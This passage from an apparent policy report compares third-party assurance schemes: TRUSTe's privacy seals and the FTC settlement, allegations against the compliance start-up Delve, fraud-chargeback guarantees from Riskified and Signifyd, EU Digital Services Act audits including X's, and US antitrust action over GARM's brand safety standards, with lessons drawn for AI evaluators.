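- Direct Revenue, whose advertising software often installed itself without consent, and Maxmoolah had left the programme. Edelman replied that both had behaved badly all along.
- Webhancer, which made tracking software, kept its seal. TRUSTe said it would have to submit the software to a separate new programme, because the website seal did not cover software.
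- FunWebProducts had never held a seal. TRUSTe blamed a database error for its place on the member list.

The database error affects the main result. Edelman found six other near-identical sites from the same owner on the list. If all seven were listed by mistake and were among his 50 untrustworthy sites, then 43 of the remaining 917 were untrustworthy. That is 4.7 per cent, still nearly twice the rate for uncertified sites.

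Hodge added that some companies were no longer in the programme because Edelman had pointed them out. Edelman, an outside researcher whom TRUSTe did not pay, had done part of its monitoring.

### The FTC's case

Fifteen years after it endorsed privacy seals, the FTC took action against TRUSTe. The FTC's *Complaint* contains two charges.

TRUSTe's published rules required it to recertify every company with a seal each year, but it skipped the review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013.

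The second concerns its non-profit status. Before July 2008, TRUSTe required clients to describe it in their privacy policies as "an independent, non-profit organization". After it became a for-profit company, it kept recertifying clients who had not removed those words, and some policies still contained them in autumn 2013.

TRUSTe (2014) said the skipped reviews made up less than 10 per cent of those due and involved clients with multi-year agreements. Its chief executive, Chris Babel, told the Associated Press (2014) that TRUSTe had reviewed "the vast majority" of these clients every other year. This explanation suggests that TRUSTe had a weak incentive to review clients mid-contract, because they had no renewal to decide on and skipping the check put little income at risk.

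In November 2014, the FTC announced that the commissioners had voted 5–0 to accept the settlement, though one of them rejected the second charge. In *Partial Dissent of Commissioner Maureen K. Ohlhausen*, Ohlhausen (2014) argued that the description was true when TRUSTe supplied it, and that TRUSTe later asked clients to change it, though it usually did not insist. She supported the charge about skipped reviews because consumers place special trust in a certifier.

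Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* of March 2015, TRUSTe paid $200,000 and neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order bars it from misrepresenting how it checks companies, how often it does so, or its own corporate status. For ten years it also had to give the FTC sworn details of how it assessed members of its children's privacy programme.

The payment comes to less than $200 per skipped review, below the lowest fee for a seal in 2008. A group of consumer and child health organisations objected in the Center for Digital Democracy's *Stronger Sanctions Needed for TRUSTe’s Violation of the Public Trust*.

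Both charges concerned what TRUSTe told the public, not the quality of its standards. The complaint does not allege that any company whose review TRUSTe skipped had mishandled personal data. If TRUSTe had promised a review every two years and carried it out, the first charge would have failed, however superficial the reviews were. Visitors could not easily hold TRUSTe to account themselves, because its terms prohibited them from relying on its certifications.

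TRUSTe was still a non-profit when Edelman collected his member list and when the skipped reviews began. Non-profit status did not prevent either problem.

### Security certificates and the Delve allegations

Business customers often ask software suppliers for similar proof that their data will be safe. Two common forms are a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm assesses a supplier's controls, and certification to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The supplier usually pays for both and may lose sales while it waits for the report or certificate.

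Delve, an American start-up, uses AI to speed up this work. It reached a valuation of $300 million and joined the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused it of faking compliance for hundreds of customers (deepdelver, *Delve*, 2026). According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the writer alleged that Delve fabricated evidence and sent customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports. Y Combinator then quietly dropped the company.

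Y Combinator's decision does not prove the allegations, and an anonymous accuser is hard to assess. If the allegations are true, Delve's conduct was worse than anything the FTC alleged against TRUSTe, which skipped reviews but was not accused of inventing evidence. IANS, a security research firm, warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates could also face liability.

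## Payment fraud vendors that cover the merchant's losses

Riskified and Signifyd screen orders for online shops and repay the shop if an order they approved turns out to be fraudulent. They invite shops to rely on their decisions, whereas TRUSTe's terms prohibited visitors from relying on its certifications.

These vendors cover a loss called a chargeback. Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number to buy a camera, and the cardholder disputes the charge. If the bank sides with the cardholder, it takes the money back from the shop, which has usually sent the camera by then.

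Some chargebacks come from customers who dispute a purchase they really made, perhaps to avoid a tedious return. The industry calls this friendly fraud, and it is often difficult to distinguish from fraud by a thief, according to Riskified's *Form 20-F* for 2025, its annual report to American regulators.

Fortune (2021) named Macy's, Wayfair and GoPro among Riskified's better-known customers. The guarantee works in four steps.

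1. The shop's systems send the order to Riskified with hundreds of details about it.
2. Riskified's software compares the order with past orders from many shops, and approves or declines it in real time.
3. Riskified charges a percentage of the value of the orders it approves, and nothing for those it declines.
4. If an approved order leads to an eligible chargeback, Riskified repays the full value of the order, usually as a credit on a later invoice.

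Signifyd covers only "eligible" chargebacks, although it advertises that "you'll never have to worry about a chargeback again". Its *Eligible Chargeback Criteria* lists the kinds of chargeback that each service covers and has a section on exclusions. Guaranteed Fraud Protection covers payments that the cardholder did not authorise or does not recognise. Shops need a broader package to also cover claims that a parcel never arrived.

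### A $100 order

Take a $100 order from a shop with a 30 per cent margin, so the goods cost the shop $70. The shop gains $30 if the order is genuine and loses $70 if it is fraudulent. If *p* is the chance of fraud, the shop's expected profit is

30 × (1 − *p*) − 70 × *p* = 30 − 100*p*

This is positive as long as *p* is below 30 per cent. A shop without a guarantee should therefore accept some quite suspicious orders.

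Suppose a vendor charges $1 to approve an order and owes the shop $100 if the order is fraudulent. If the chance of fraud is *p*, the vendor's expected profit in dollars is 1 − 100*p*, so it should approve the order only if *p* is below 1 per cent.

| Chance of fraud | Shop's expected profit without a guarantee | Vendor's expected profit from approving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $29.90 | $0.90 |
| 1% | $29 | $0 |
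| 5% | $25 | −$4 |
| 10% | $20 | −$9 |
| 30% | $0 | −$29 |
| 40% | −$10 | −$39 |

The guarantee stops the vendor from approving orders carelessly, but it also gives the vendor a reason to refuse good customers. If orders have a 10 per cent chance of fraud, the shop would make an average of $20 per order by accepting them, but the vendor would still rather decline them.

A guarantee also changes the shop's incentives. The shop receives $100 whether the buyer is honest or a thief, and keeps $29 after paying for the goods and the vendor's fee, so it would like the vendor to approve every order. It also has less reason to take its own precautions, and could save money by sending the vendor only its most suspicious orders. Riskified bases each shop's fee partly on its past fraud, its industry and region, and how many of its orders it submits, which gives some protection against both problems.

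A real shop that refuses an honest customer may lose years of later purchases, which is a reason to accept more risk. But Signifyd says that banks authorise more of a shop's payments over time if it has few chargebacks.

### Promising a minimum approval rate

Riskified also promises a minimum approval rate in its contracts to limit unnecessary refusals. The company says this rate is typically higher than the shop could achieve on its own. If Riskified falls short, the shop can generally claim a credit on its invoice. Signifyd distinguishes this kind of promise, a service-level agreement, from the financial guarantee that repays a chargeback in full.

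In an invented example of how the two promises work together, a shop sends the vendor 1,000 orders of $100 each, with the same margin and fee as before. Of these, 900 have a 0.1 per cent chance of fraud, 60 have a 5 per cent chance and 40 have a 50 per cent chance.

If the contract sets no minimum approval rate, the vendor approves only the 900 safest orders. It earns $900 in fees, expects to repay $90 and makes $810. If the contract requires it to approve 96 per cent of orders, it also approves the 60 with a 5 per cent chance of fraud. Its fees rise to $960 and its expected repayments to $390, so it makes $570, which is $240 less. The shop gains $29 on each of the extra orders, or $1,740 in total, so it could pay a higher fee and both would still be better off. Riskified charges according to the approval rate it promises.

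The vendor could meet its approval-rate target by approving orders at random, but it has a reason to approve the safest ones because it covers the losses from fraud. The shop can check the approval rate by counting orders, without knowing which refused customers were honest.

But a vendor could approve 96 per cent of orders overall while refusing almost everyone from one country. Those customers have no contract with the vendor and may not know that it exists. Riskified holds purchase histories for more than a billion people, so someone wrongly suspected at one shop could conceivably be refused at others.

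### Riskified's fees and losses

Riskified reports the following figures. The last two columns divide revenue and repayments by the value of the orders it reviewed.

| Year | Orders reviewed | Revenue | Net chargeback costs | Revenue per $100 reviewed | Chargeback costs per $100 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $123.1 billion | $297.6 million | $121.8 million | 24 cents | 10 cents |
| 2024 | $141.2 billion | $327.5 million | $131.7 million | 23 cents | 9 cents |
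| 2025 | $155.1 billion | $344.6 million | $143.2 million | 22 cents | 9 cents |

Riskified's real fee is far below the $1 in the example. It is somewhat more than 22 cents per $100 on an approved order, because the 22-cent average includes declined orders, which earn nothing. At that fee, an order with a 1 per cent chance of fraud would probably lose Riskified money, so the pressure to refuse customers is stronger than the example suggests.

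Chargebacks cost Riskified about 42 per cent of its revenue in 2025, not counting another $32.9 million that it successfully disputed. Riskified has never made an annual profit, and it lost $27.6 million that year.

A vendor that missed twice as much fraud would spend about 83 per cent of the same fees on repayments. This guarantee would therefore be expensive for a bad vendor to offer, whereas an untrustworthy website could buy TRUSTe's seal for the same fee as an honest one.

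These accounts are also better evidence of quality than Facebook's accuracy scores or a brand safety rate, because Riskified records an expense when it has to repay a fraudulent order it approved, and outside accountants audit the total.

It is still hard to say how much better Riskified is than a merchant working alone. Riskified has historically had to pay on about 0.1 per cent of its guarantees, while merchants in the Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026) said that on average 3.5 per cent of the orders they accepted turned out to be fraudulent. The merchants' figure is self-reported and may include fraud that never led to an eligible chargeback. Riskified also mainly serves large merchants and can refuse the riskiest orders.

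### How many good customers do shops refuse?

Riskified records no expense when it turns away an honest customer, which the industry calls a false decline. The merchant loses the sale and usually never learns that the order was good.

The Merchant Risk Council, a trade association for payment and fraud specialists, worked with Visa Acceptance Solutions and Verifi to survey 1,278 professionals in 37 countries (Merchant Risk Council, 2026). Merchants said they rejected an average of 5.2 per cent of online orders because they suspected fraud.

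Estimates of how many rejected orders were genuine vary widely. Fiserv, a payments company, cites the council's 2024 survey, in which merchants rejected 6 per cent of orders and between 2 and 10 per cent of those were legitimate, or 0.12 to 0.6 per cent of all orders. Signifyd cites an estimate by the research firm Datos Insights that puts false declines at 1.51 per cent of online sales. Signifyd's definition includes refusals by banks, which may explain part of the gap.

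Fiserv also quotes another study's estimate of $81 billion a year. Riskified estimates that the orders it reviews make up about 2.5 per cent of online sales worldwide, which implies total sales of roughly $6.2 trillion. On that basis, $81 billion would be 1.3 per cent of sales, close to the Datos figure.

Signifyd adds that, in the 2026 survey, most merchants' own averages for false declines ran as high as 10 per cent of orders. This is hard to reconcile with merchants rejecting only 5.2 per cent of orders. The 10 per cent may be a share of rejected orders, as in the 2024 survey. Both Signifyd and Fiserv have a commercial interest in the subject, and a large estimate helps to sell tools that reduce false declines.

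The lowest estimates look too low, however. For only 2 to 10 per cent of rejected orders to be genuine, a shop or vendor would have to separate thieves from honest customers almost perfectly, or accept most doubtful orders. It seems more likely that merchants count only the false declines they hear about. Datos Insights' *E-Commerce Fraud Landscape and Trends* (2024) distinguishes merchants' perceptions of their false decline rates from the actual rates.

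*False Declines*, a blog post by the fraud detection vendor SEON, recommends that shops record the reason for every refusal and contact a sample of the refused customers to find out how many were refused by mistake. SEON warns that without this count, rules only get stricter, because nobody gets blamed for tightening them.

A thief who gets such a call can lie, so a better test is to accept a small random sample of the orders that the vendor declined and wait for chargebacks. If a shop accepted 500 such orders of $100 each and half were fraudulent, it would lose $17,500 on the bad ones and make $7,500 on the good ones. The net cost of $10,000 would be modest for the shops Riskified mainly serves, which sell more than $75 million a year online. Riskified already lets merchants override its refusals, but it doesn't guarantee those orders.

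A shop can sometimes reduce fraud without wrongly declining more orders. Members of the Merchant Risk Council reject 2.8 per cent of orders, compared with 5.2 per cent at large companies outside it, and they also report less fraud. Better detection could explain both differences. But the survey behind these figures included only 63 fraud specialists from member companies, and members may have safer customers.

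### Selling a score without the guarantee

Other vendors give the merchant a risk score or a recommendation but don't cover its fraud losses. Riskified says these competitors usually charge less. It also sells some reviews without a guarantee, for a fixed fee per order. Under Stripe's *Chargeback Protection Terms*, fraud analytics come with a merchant's account, and the merchant can separately enrol in cover for certain fraud losses.

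The clear advantage of a score is that the shop can set its own threshold. The shop in the example could accept orders with up to a 30 per cent chance of fraud. By the same calculation, a seller whose digital goods cost it $5 per $100 sale could accept up to a 95 per cent chance, although its banks would object well before it reached that level. Also, a vendor that charges the same fee for every order it scores earns nothing extra by recommending a refusal.

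Without the guarantee, the vendor doesn't directly lose money when its scores are wrong. The shop can make up for this by comparing the scores with the chargebacks that arrive over the next few months, and changing vendors if the scores were poor. A large shop can do this well, but the guarantee is more useful to a small shop, which may see too little fraud to tell a bad vendor from bad luck.

Part of the higher price of a guarantee pays for insurance. In its accounts, Riskified assigns $142.4 million of its 2025 revenue to the guarantee, based on what another company would charge to take on the risk. It spent almost exactly that amount on chargebacks.

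### When a vendor can afford to pay for its mistakes

Four features of card fraud make the guarantee workable. Anyone who wants AI evaluators to cover losses in the same way should ask whether AI has those features too.

1. Losses are frequent. If each chargeback in 2025 had been for $200, Riskified would have paid for about 700,000 of them. With so many, it can estimate the right price from experience. Even so, its losses sometimes rise for several quarters after it takes on a large shop in a new industry or region.
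2. Losses soon become visible. More than 90 per cent of Riskified's chargebacks arrive within 90 days of the sale, and its liability generally ends after six months. It can quickly correct its software and refuse similar orders.
3. Each loss traces back to one decision. Riskified approved a particular order, and the cardholder's bank then ruled on it. The bank may be wrong, as friendly fraud shows, but neither Riskified nor the shop chose it.
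4. Each loss is small enough to pay. Riskified's average approved order is worth less than $200.

Riskified could not cover its guarantees if too many orders proved fraudulent at once. At the end of 2025 it had guaranteed $60.8 billion of orders that could still lead to chargebacks, and it held $297.6 million in cash, deposits and short-term investments. It would owe about $61 million at its usual loss rate of 0.1 per cent, but about $304 million at 0.5 per cent, which is more than it held.

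Riskified says that large fraud attacks typically hit a single shop or industry, which makes such a loss unlikely. But it developed its software mostly during a long period of economic growth and warns that it has not tested the software extensively in a recession.

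## Compulsory audits of large platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

The largest online platforms in the EU buy audits because the law requires them to, whereas online shops buy fraud guarantees because fraud costs them money. Article 37 of the DSA applies to every "very large" platform and search engine, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must hire an independent auditor at least once a year to assess whether it meets its duties under the DSA. Of the seven cases, this one is the closest to a law that requires AI audits.

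### What the law asks of auditors and platforms

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, sets the main terms for the audits. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) adds detail.

- **Payment:** The platform chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result.
- **Independence:** The audit firm cannot have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must not do so for 12 months afterwards.
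- **Rotation:** A firm can audit the same platform for up to ten years in a row.
- **Access:** The platform must open its data and premises to the auditor and answer questions.
- **Confidence:** The auditor needs "reasonable assurance", the higher of the two levels that accountants use.
- **Conclusions:** For each duty, the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" (the platform complies but should improve something) or "negative". One negative makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion must explain why.
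- **Follow-up:** The platform must respond to the auditor's recommendations and give reasons if it rejects any. It has three months to publish the audit, according to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

Platforms pay for their own audits under this model, and the safeguards have gaps. An audit firm can sell a platform unrelated services, such as tax advice, while auditing its content moderation.

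The independence rule is also hard to check from outside. Article 37 applies it to the whole auditing firm. FTI Consulting, which audited X in 2024, declared that none of its assigned specialists had worked on any X matter in the previous 12 months. FTI said it had also checked for conflicts of interest, but its declaration, printed in X's *Independent Audit* (2024), does not cover whether other parts of the firm had sold X-related services.

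### Three firms won most of the work

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). Many of these firms already had relationships with the platforms (Tech Policy Press, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*). For the other two audits, X hired FTI and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a smaller firm.

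Of the 19 services in the first round, 17 kept their auditor for the second. Only X and AliExpress changed.

### Results of the first two rounds

KPMG, itself one of the auditors, has published the fullest counts. The table combines the overall opinions and the conclusions on individual duties from its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

| | Published in 2024 | Published in 2025 |
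|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall: negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall: positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall: positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 negative reports in the first round, presumably because it includes the two that gave no overall opinion. In the second round, the pornography site Stripchat received the only fully positive opinion and Snapchat the only "positive with comments".

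The overall opinion is nearly useless for comparing platforms, because a platform that fails one minor duty gets the same negative opinion as one that fails twenty. A negative opinion is also hard to avoid when there are many duties. If a platform has 50 duties and a 6 per cent chance of failing each one, independently of the others, its chance of avoiding a negative opinion is 0.94^50, or about 5 per cent.

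A negative opinion can mean only that the auditor was unable to assess some duties. In 2025 X's new auditor, BDO, gave it a negative overall opinion without finding it in breach of any duty. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) explains that the opinion would have been "positive with comments" if BDO had been able to assess ten duties that the Commission was investigating. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram faced a similar problem and issued no overall opinion. Google Play's auditor gave more information by splitting "negative" into partial compliance and non-compliance (Google, 2025).

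The conclusions on individual duties are more useful, but KPMG's percentages must leave out the cases in which auditors declined to conclude, because the three figures add up to 100 in both years. Such cases were common, and 9 of the 19 services had more than one in the first round, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025). In the second round, Facebook, Instagram and the fashion retailer Zalando had the highest shares of these cases. Zalando's auditor cited a lack of evidence, while the main reason for Facebook and Instagram was the Commission's investigations.

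### Different methods for the same duties

Auditors can test compliance in two ways. A test of controls checks whether the company has a process that should keep it compliant. A substantive test checks the result, for instance by reporting an illegal post and timing the reply. In the first round, substantive tests or a mixture of the two made up about 80 per cent of the procedures. KPMG attributes this partly to platforms having had little time to build controls.

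Auditors treated one duty in three different ways. The duty concerns independent bodies that settle disputes between users and platforms, but the Commission had not yet published its list of approved bodies. Zalando's auditor declined to give an opinion, some auditors left the duty out of their reports, and others gave a positive conclusion because the platform had prepared as far as it could.

Platforms must also let users label their posts as advertising. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares the audits of eight platforms popular with influencers. All eight passed, although the auditors interpreted this duty differently and some tested compliance more rigorously than others.

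The vaguest duties require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or public health. Albert reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had documented a process. Platforms must also assess risks before they launch a feature that could have a critical impact. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to do this, but avoided saying that any particular feature should have been assessed.

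### X's audit and the Commission's findings

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. Its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) found that X had broken three duties, all of which FTI had audited the year before. The decision offers a rare chance to compare an auditor's conclusions with a regulator's. FTI finished its work on 26 August 2024, more than six weeks after the Commission issued preliminary findings against X on the same three duties.

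| Duty | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 | Commission, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not deceiving users through design | Negative | No conclusion | Breach |
| Public archive of advertisements | Positive with comments on the search tool, positive on its contents | No conclusion | Breach |
| Researchers' access to public data | Positive | No conclusion | Breach |

FTI and the Commission both found against X on deceptive design, but for different reasons. The Commission objected to X selling the blue checkmark, which Twitter had used to show that it had verified who an account belonged to. FTI tested the site, including its paid subscriptions, and found no "obviously deceptive or manipulative design", but gave X a negative conclusion because it had no structured process for spotting manipulative designs. X could have fixed that by writing a better procedure, without ending checkmark sales.

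FTI found part of the problem with X's advertising archive. The law requires that outsiders be able to search the archive through an API, which lets software fetch data directly. When FTI tried the API, it received an error and could not reach reasonable assurance that the API worked, but it still concluded that X was "compliant with this obligation overall". The European Commission later wrote that the failed test "alone points to a lack of compliance". X says that a bug caused the error the Commission encountered in its own trials, and that it fixed the bug on 13 July 2024, as soon as it had identified it.

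FTI also criticized the archive's search tool for being too difficult for an average user and for searching only one country at a time. The Commission cited this criticism in its decision. FTI's finding does not mention that X made users wait 200 seconds for a report that the Commission obtained in 15 seconds.

FTI missed a bigger problem with the archive's contents. It checked that the advertisements its searches returned had the required details, and reported a "high level of assurance". That test could not reveal advertisements missing from the archive. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the French institute ISC-PIF, instead started with 31,362 advertisements that X had shown to 151 users in France. In a random sample of 250, only 58 per cent appeared in the archive's search results. Bouchaud's study was dated May 2024, while FTI was still working on its audit. Adalytics also started from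 known cases, using bots, and an AI evaluator could do the same by planting faults and counting how many a developer's monitoring system catches.

Zornetta (2026) describes the DSA as a "multi-layered transparency framework" in which audits are one of several tools. In this case, an outside researcher found what the audit had missed.

FTI missed the breach on researchers' access altogether, giving X a clean positive conclusion and no recommendations. Tech Policy Press' *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* summarises the four failures the Commission found: X interpreted eligibility too narrowly, reviewed applications badly, limited how much data researchers could get and for how long, and prohibited them from collecting public data independently.

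FTI's reasoning on this duty appears to be mistaken. It wrote that X's lack of documented evidence was acceptable because no regulator had yet made a request. Under this duty, however, researchers apply to the platform themselves, so no regulator needs to ask. The same sentence appears in FTI's finding on a neighbouring duty, where it makes sense, and FTI may have copied it from there. FTI also says in this finding that it reviewed some researchers' applications and saw no unreasonable refusals.

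FTI had therefore recorded a failure on one of the three duties, but it was not the failure for which the Commission fined X. In its defence, X told the Commission that the audit had reached a positive conclusion on the archive. The Commission replied that it did not have to accept an audit's outcome "at face-value".

The comparison is somewhat unfair to FTI. It had about five months, whereas the Commission took two years from opening its case. X's experts were often unavailable, some documents were redacted, and X withheld information it considered legally or commercially privileged. X also disputed the Commission's findings, which are a regulator's view and may not be entirely correct. But testing the API and counting missing advertisements did not require the Commission's powers.

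FTI showed little sign of trying to please its client, X. It gave X negative conclusions on at least seven duties and was the only first-round auditor to give any platform a negative conclusion on systemic risks. The record looks more like the result of shallow testing, which a better choice of auditor would not necessarily fix.

### X replaces its auditor

X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risks. It said that the Commission was still investigating, that the rules were unclear and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. X then hired BDO for the next audit.

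BDO declined to conclude on ten duties under investigation, including all three that led to the fine. It followed guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The coalition argues that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

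That is a reasonable ground for caution, but a weak reason to give no opinion at all. An auditor can test whether an API works without the Commission's files. FTI audited these duties during the same investigation, and for this reason the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) cites it as an example for the larger firms. The guidance also means that audits give no opinion in the areas where a regulator has seen signs of trouble, and an investigation can last for years.

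X's results improved sharply on paper. FTI had given it at least seven negative conclusions, and BDO gave it none. BDO declined to conclude on three of those seven duties and gave positive conclusions, with or without comments, on the other four. X may have fixed the problems with those four, or BDO may have been easier to satisfy.

### Have the platforms captured their auditors?

In *Taming the few* (2021), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned, while the DSA was still a draft, that the platforms could capture the independent audits on which the law would rely.

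This is a serious worry because the market has so few clients. KPMG counted 25 services that needed an audit in 2025, and Google alone runs five of them. An audit firm known for harshness could lose a large part of the market by upsetting a few clients. Competition made New York's garages more lenient even though they had thousands of drivers as potential customers.

Albert sees X's change of auditor as a possible case of "audit capture". The sequence is suspicious because X received a critical audit, refused to act on it, and then hired a new auditor from a group whose published guidance made its silence predictable. But nothing published shows why X switched. The DSA does not require a platform to keep its auditor, and some other EU audit rules force companies to change firms regularly to protect independence.

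The overall results are also hard to explain by auditor capture alone. In 2025, 43 per cent of reports contained a negative conclusion on the duty to tell people promptly what the platform had decided about a reported post and how to challenge the decision. TRUSTe, by contrast, hardly ever revoked a seal. DSA auditors seem willing to fail a client on a specific, testable duty, but they are more timid about vague duties and duties under investigation.

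Auditors can reasonably attribute some of that timidity to the lack of defined criteria. Deloitte's *Spotlight on the year 1 DSA audit outcomes* says that platforms interpreted the law's terms differently, which led to significant variations. KPMG found many of the platforms' own benchmarks ambiguous or hard to audit. BDO's report says X is responsible for interpreting its duties and "developing benchmarks, as needed". A company benefits from helping to write the criteria it is audited against, but an auditor that invented stricter criteria would have had little legal support for them.

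This defence works for systemic risks, where the DSA does not define how much risk is too much, but not for the advertising archive, because the law plainly requires an API and FTI's test of it failed.

Auditors also say that first-year audits establish a baseline from which platforms can improve. The share of negative conclusions fell from 11 to 6 per cent in the second year, which KPMG calls a steady improvement. Some of the improvement is probably real, since many first-year failures were missing documents and immature processes that a company can fix in a year. But the second round included four new services, and the share can also fall when an auditor declines to reach a conclusion, as happened at X. To measure progress properly, someone would have to follow the same duties at the same platforms, count every refusal to conclude and repeat a sample of the tests.

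Wikipedia's results are another reason to be careful with these percentages. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion in the first round but had the highest share of negative conclusions in the second, apparently with the same auditor. Part of the increase may come from KPMG's method, which applied the auditor's single opinion on each article of the law to every duty within that article.

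### An audit to check the remedy

The Commission is now relying on another audit to check whether X has fixed two of the three breaches. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to improve its advertising archive and give researchers better access (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has six months to make the changes and must then submit an independent external audit of them.

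The Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, had called the plan's audit measures insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account. This time X must carry out all the auditor's recommendations, whereas in 2024 it could reject FTI's if it explained why.

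## Political pressure on brand safety standards in the United States

EU law requires platforms such as X to hire an auditor. In the United States, officials have instead used the law against organisations that set advertising standards or rate news sites. Although these officials were not clients of the organisations, they have changed which ratings the largest advertising agencies may use.

### GARM and its list of unsuitable content

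The World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), a trade association for companies that buy advertising, founded the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019 to bring together advertisers, agencies, platforms and others (House Judiciary Committee, 2023). GARM kept a shared list of content unsuitable for advertising. Twitter was a founding member, and X rejoined under Elon Musk before suing (MediaPost, *House Judiciary Report Alleges GARM Colluded With Foreign Governments*).

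The list began with the agencies that buy advertising space for brands. Six companies dominated this business: Dentsu, Havas, Interpublic (IPG), Omnicom, Publicis and WPP. In 2018 they formed the Advertiser Protection Bureau within their trade association, the 4As. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission v. Dentsu US, Inc* (2026), the complaint in a later lawsuit, describes the two documents the bureau published that September.

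- The Brand Safety Floor described content "not appropriate for any advertising support", in categories such as online piracy and spam.
- The Brand Suitability Framework used the same categories but rated content as low, medium or high risk. Each advertiser decided how much risk to accept.

GARM released its own version in September 2020, keeping a category called "Debated Sensitive Social Issues". In June 2022, it added "Misinformation" to the floor.

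A shared list of content categories makes ratings easier to compare. If one verification vendor counts a news report about a shooting as violent and another does not, an advertiser cannot compare their safety rates. To build the list into its products, a vendor can match each category to the kinds of page its software already detects, then let the customer choose a risk level. GARM wanted outside firms to do this, and in October 2020 it planned "more consistent + predictable implementation via 3rd parties".

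### The congressional report, X's lawsuit and GARM's closure

The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed the WFA in May 2023. According to MediaPost's *In GARM's Way*, the committee's staff published a report on 10 July 2024 accusing GARM of colluding to cut X's advertising revenue, trying to silence the podcaster Joe Rogan and attacking right-wing news sites. The report called GARM's conduct "likely illegal" under antitrust law, though only a court could decide that.

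X sued the WFA and several of its members on 6 August, alleging that a "massive advertiser boycott" had cost it billions of dollars (Associated Press, *Elon Musk declares 'war' on advertisers with fresh lawsuit*, 2024). Two days later, GARM said it would halt its activities because it could not afford to fight the case (Webster, *The 'ad cartel' Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down*, 2024). GARM closed on 9 August, long before a judge ruled on X's claims.

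Some defendants also made deals before any ruling. X dropped the consumer goods company Unilever from the case in October 2024. In April 2025, it agreed to drop the streaming service Twitch if Twitch met unspecified conditions (The Star, *Musk's X reaches deal to drop Twitch from lawsuit over ad spending*, 2025).

On 26 March 2026 Judge Jane Boyle dismissed X's lawsuit, writing that the company "has not stated an antitrust injury" (MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*). Antitrust law protects competition, so it was not enough for X to show that it had lost customers. If the aim was to help rival social media companies, X had not shown that the boycott let them corner the market (MLex's *X Corp. sees US antitrust claims against advertisers dismissed* (2026)).

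X lost in court and appealed, and the two sides settled in July. The WFA promised not to restart GARM or form "a similar initiative", according to MediaPost's *WFA, X Settle GARM Suit*.

### What the Federal Trade Commission's orders forbid

The FTC first restricted ad agencies' use of political ratings as a condition of a merger. Its September 2025 order allowed Omnicom to buy IPG but barred the merged company from considering a publisher's "political or ideological viewpoints" when it buys advertising space, except at a client's direction (MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard*).

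On 15 April 2026 the FTC and eight states sued Dentsu, Publicis and WPP's media-buying company, and announced settlements with all three the same day. A federal court approved the settlements. Havas, the last of the six, later accepted a similar order, which the court also approved.

FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) sets out WPP's terms, which last ten years and apply in the United States. WPP may not:

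- agree with another agency to limit business with a publisher over its news or its political or social commentary;
- agree with any third party to direct clients' spending according to political viewpoint, journalistic standards set by a third party, or commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion;
- rely on lists or ratings based on those criteria to decide where clients' advertisements run;
- offer one client's list based on those criteria to another client.

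"Political viewpoint" includes views about whether news reporting is true, so a "misinformation" label counts as a judgment about political viewpoint. The main exception is for a client's express instructions. For example, a bank can tell WPP to avoid news sites with poor reliability scores, but WPP cannot apply those scores by default.

The ban on agreements between agencies covers only news and commentary, so agencies could apparently still share a rule against piracy sites. The FTC's announcement sounds broader because it refers to agreements that would set "common brand safety standards".

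WPP must also report how many times each publisher appears on the exclusion lists that clients request for reasons of political ideology. Clients are free to request these lists, but some may hesitate if they know the government will count them.

A monitor will check WPP's compliance for five years. WPP employs and pays the monitor, but it needs the consent of FTC staff to appoint the monitor and, except for serious misconduct, to dismiss them.

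### The argument that the agencies colluded

Each agency may decide for itself to avoid a website, but an agreement among competitors to do so can be illegal. The six agencies handled about $81 billion of the $155 billion that American advertisers spent on media in 2023, or 52 per cent, an average of about 9 per cent each. A publisher excluded by one agency could still sell to the others, but if all six excluded it, it could lose access to about half the market.

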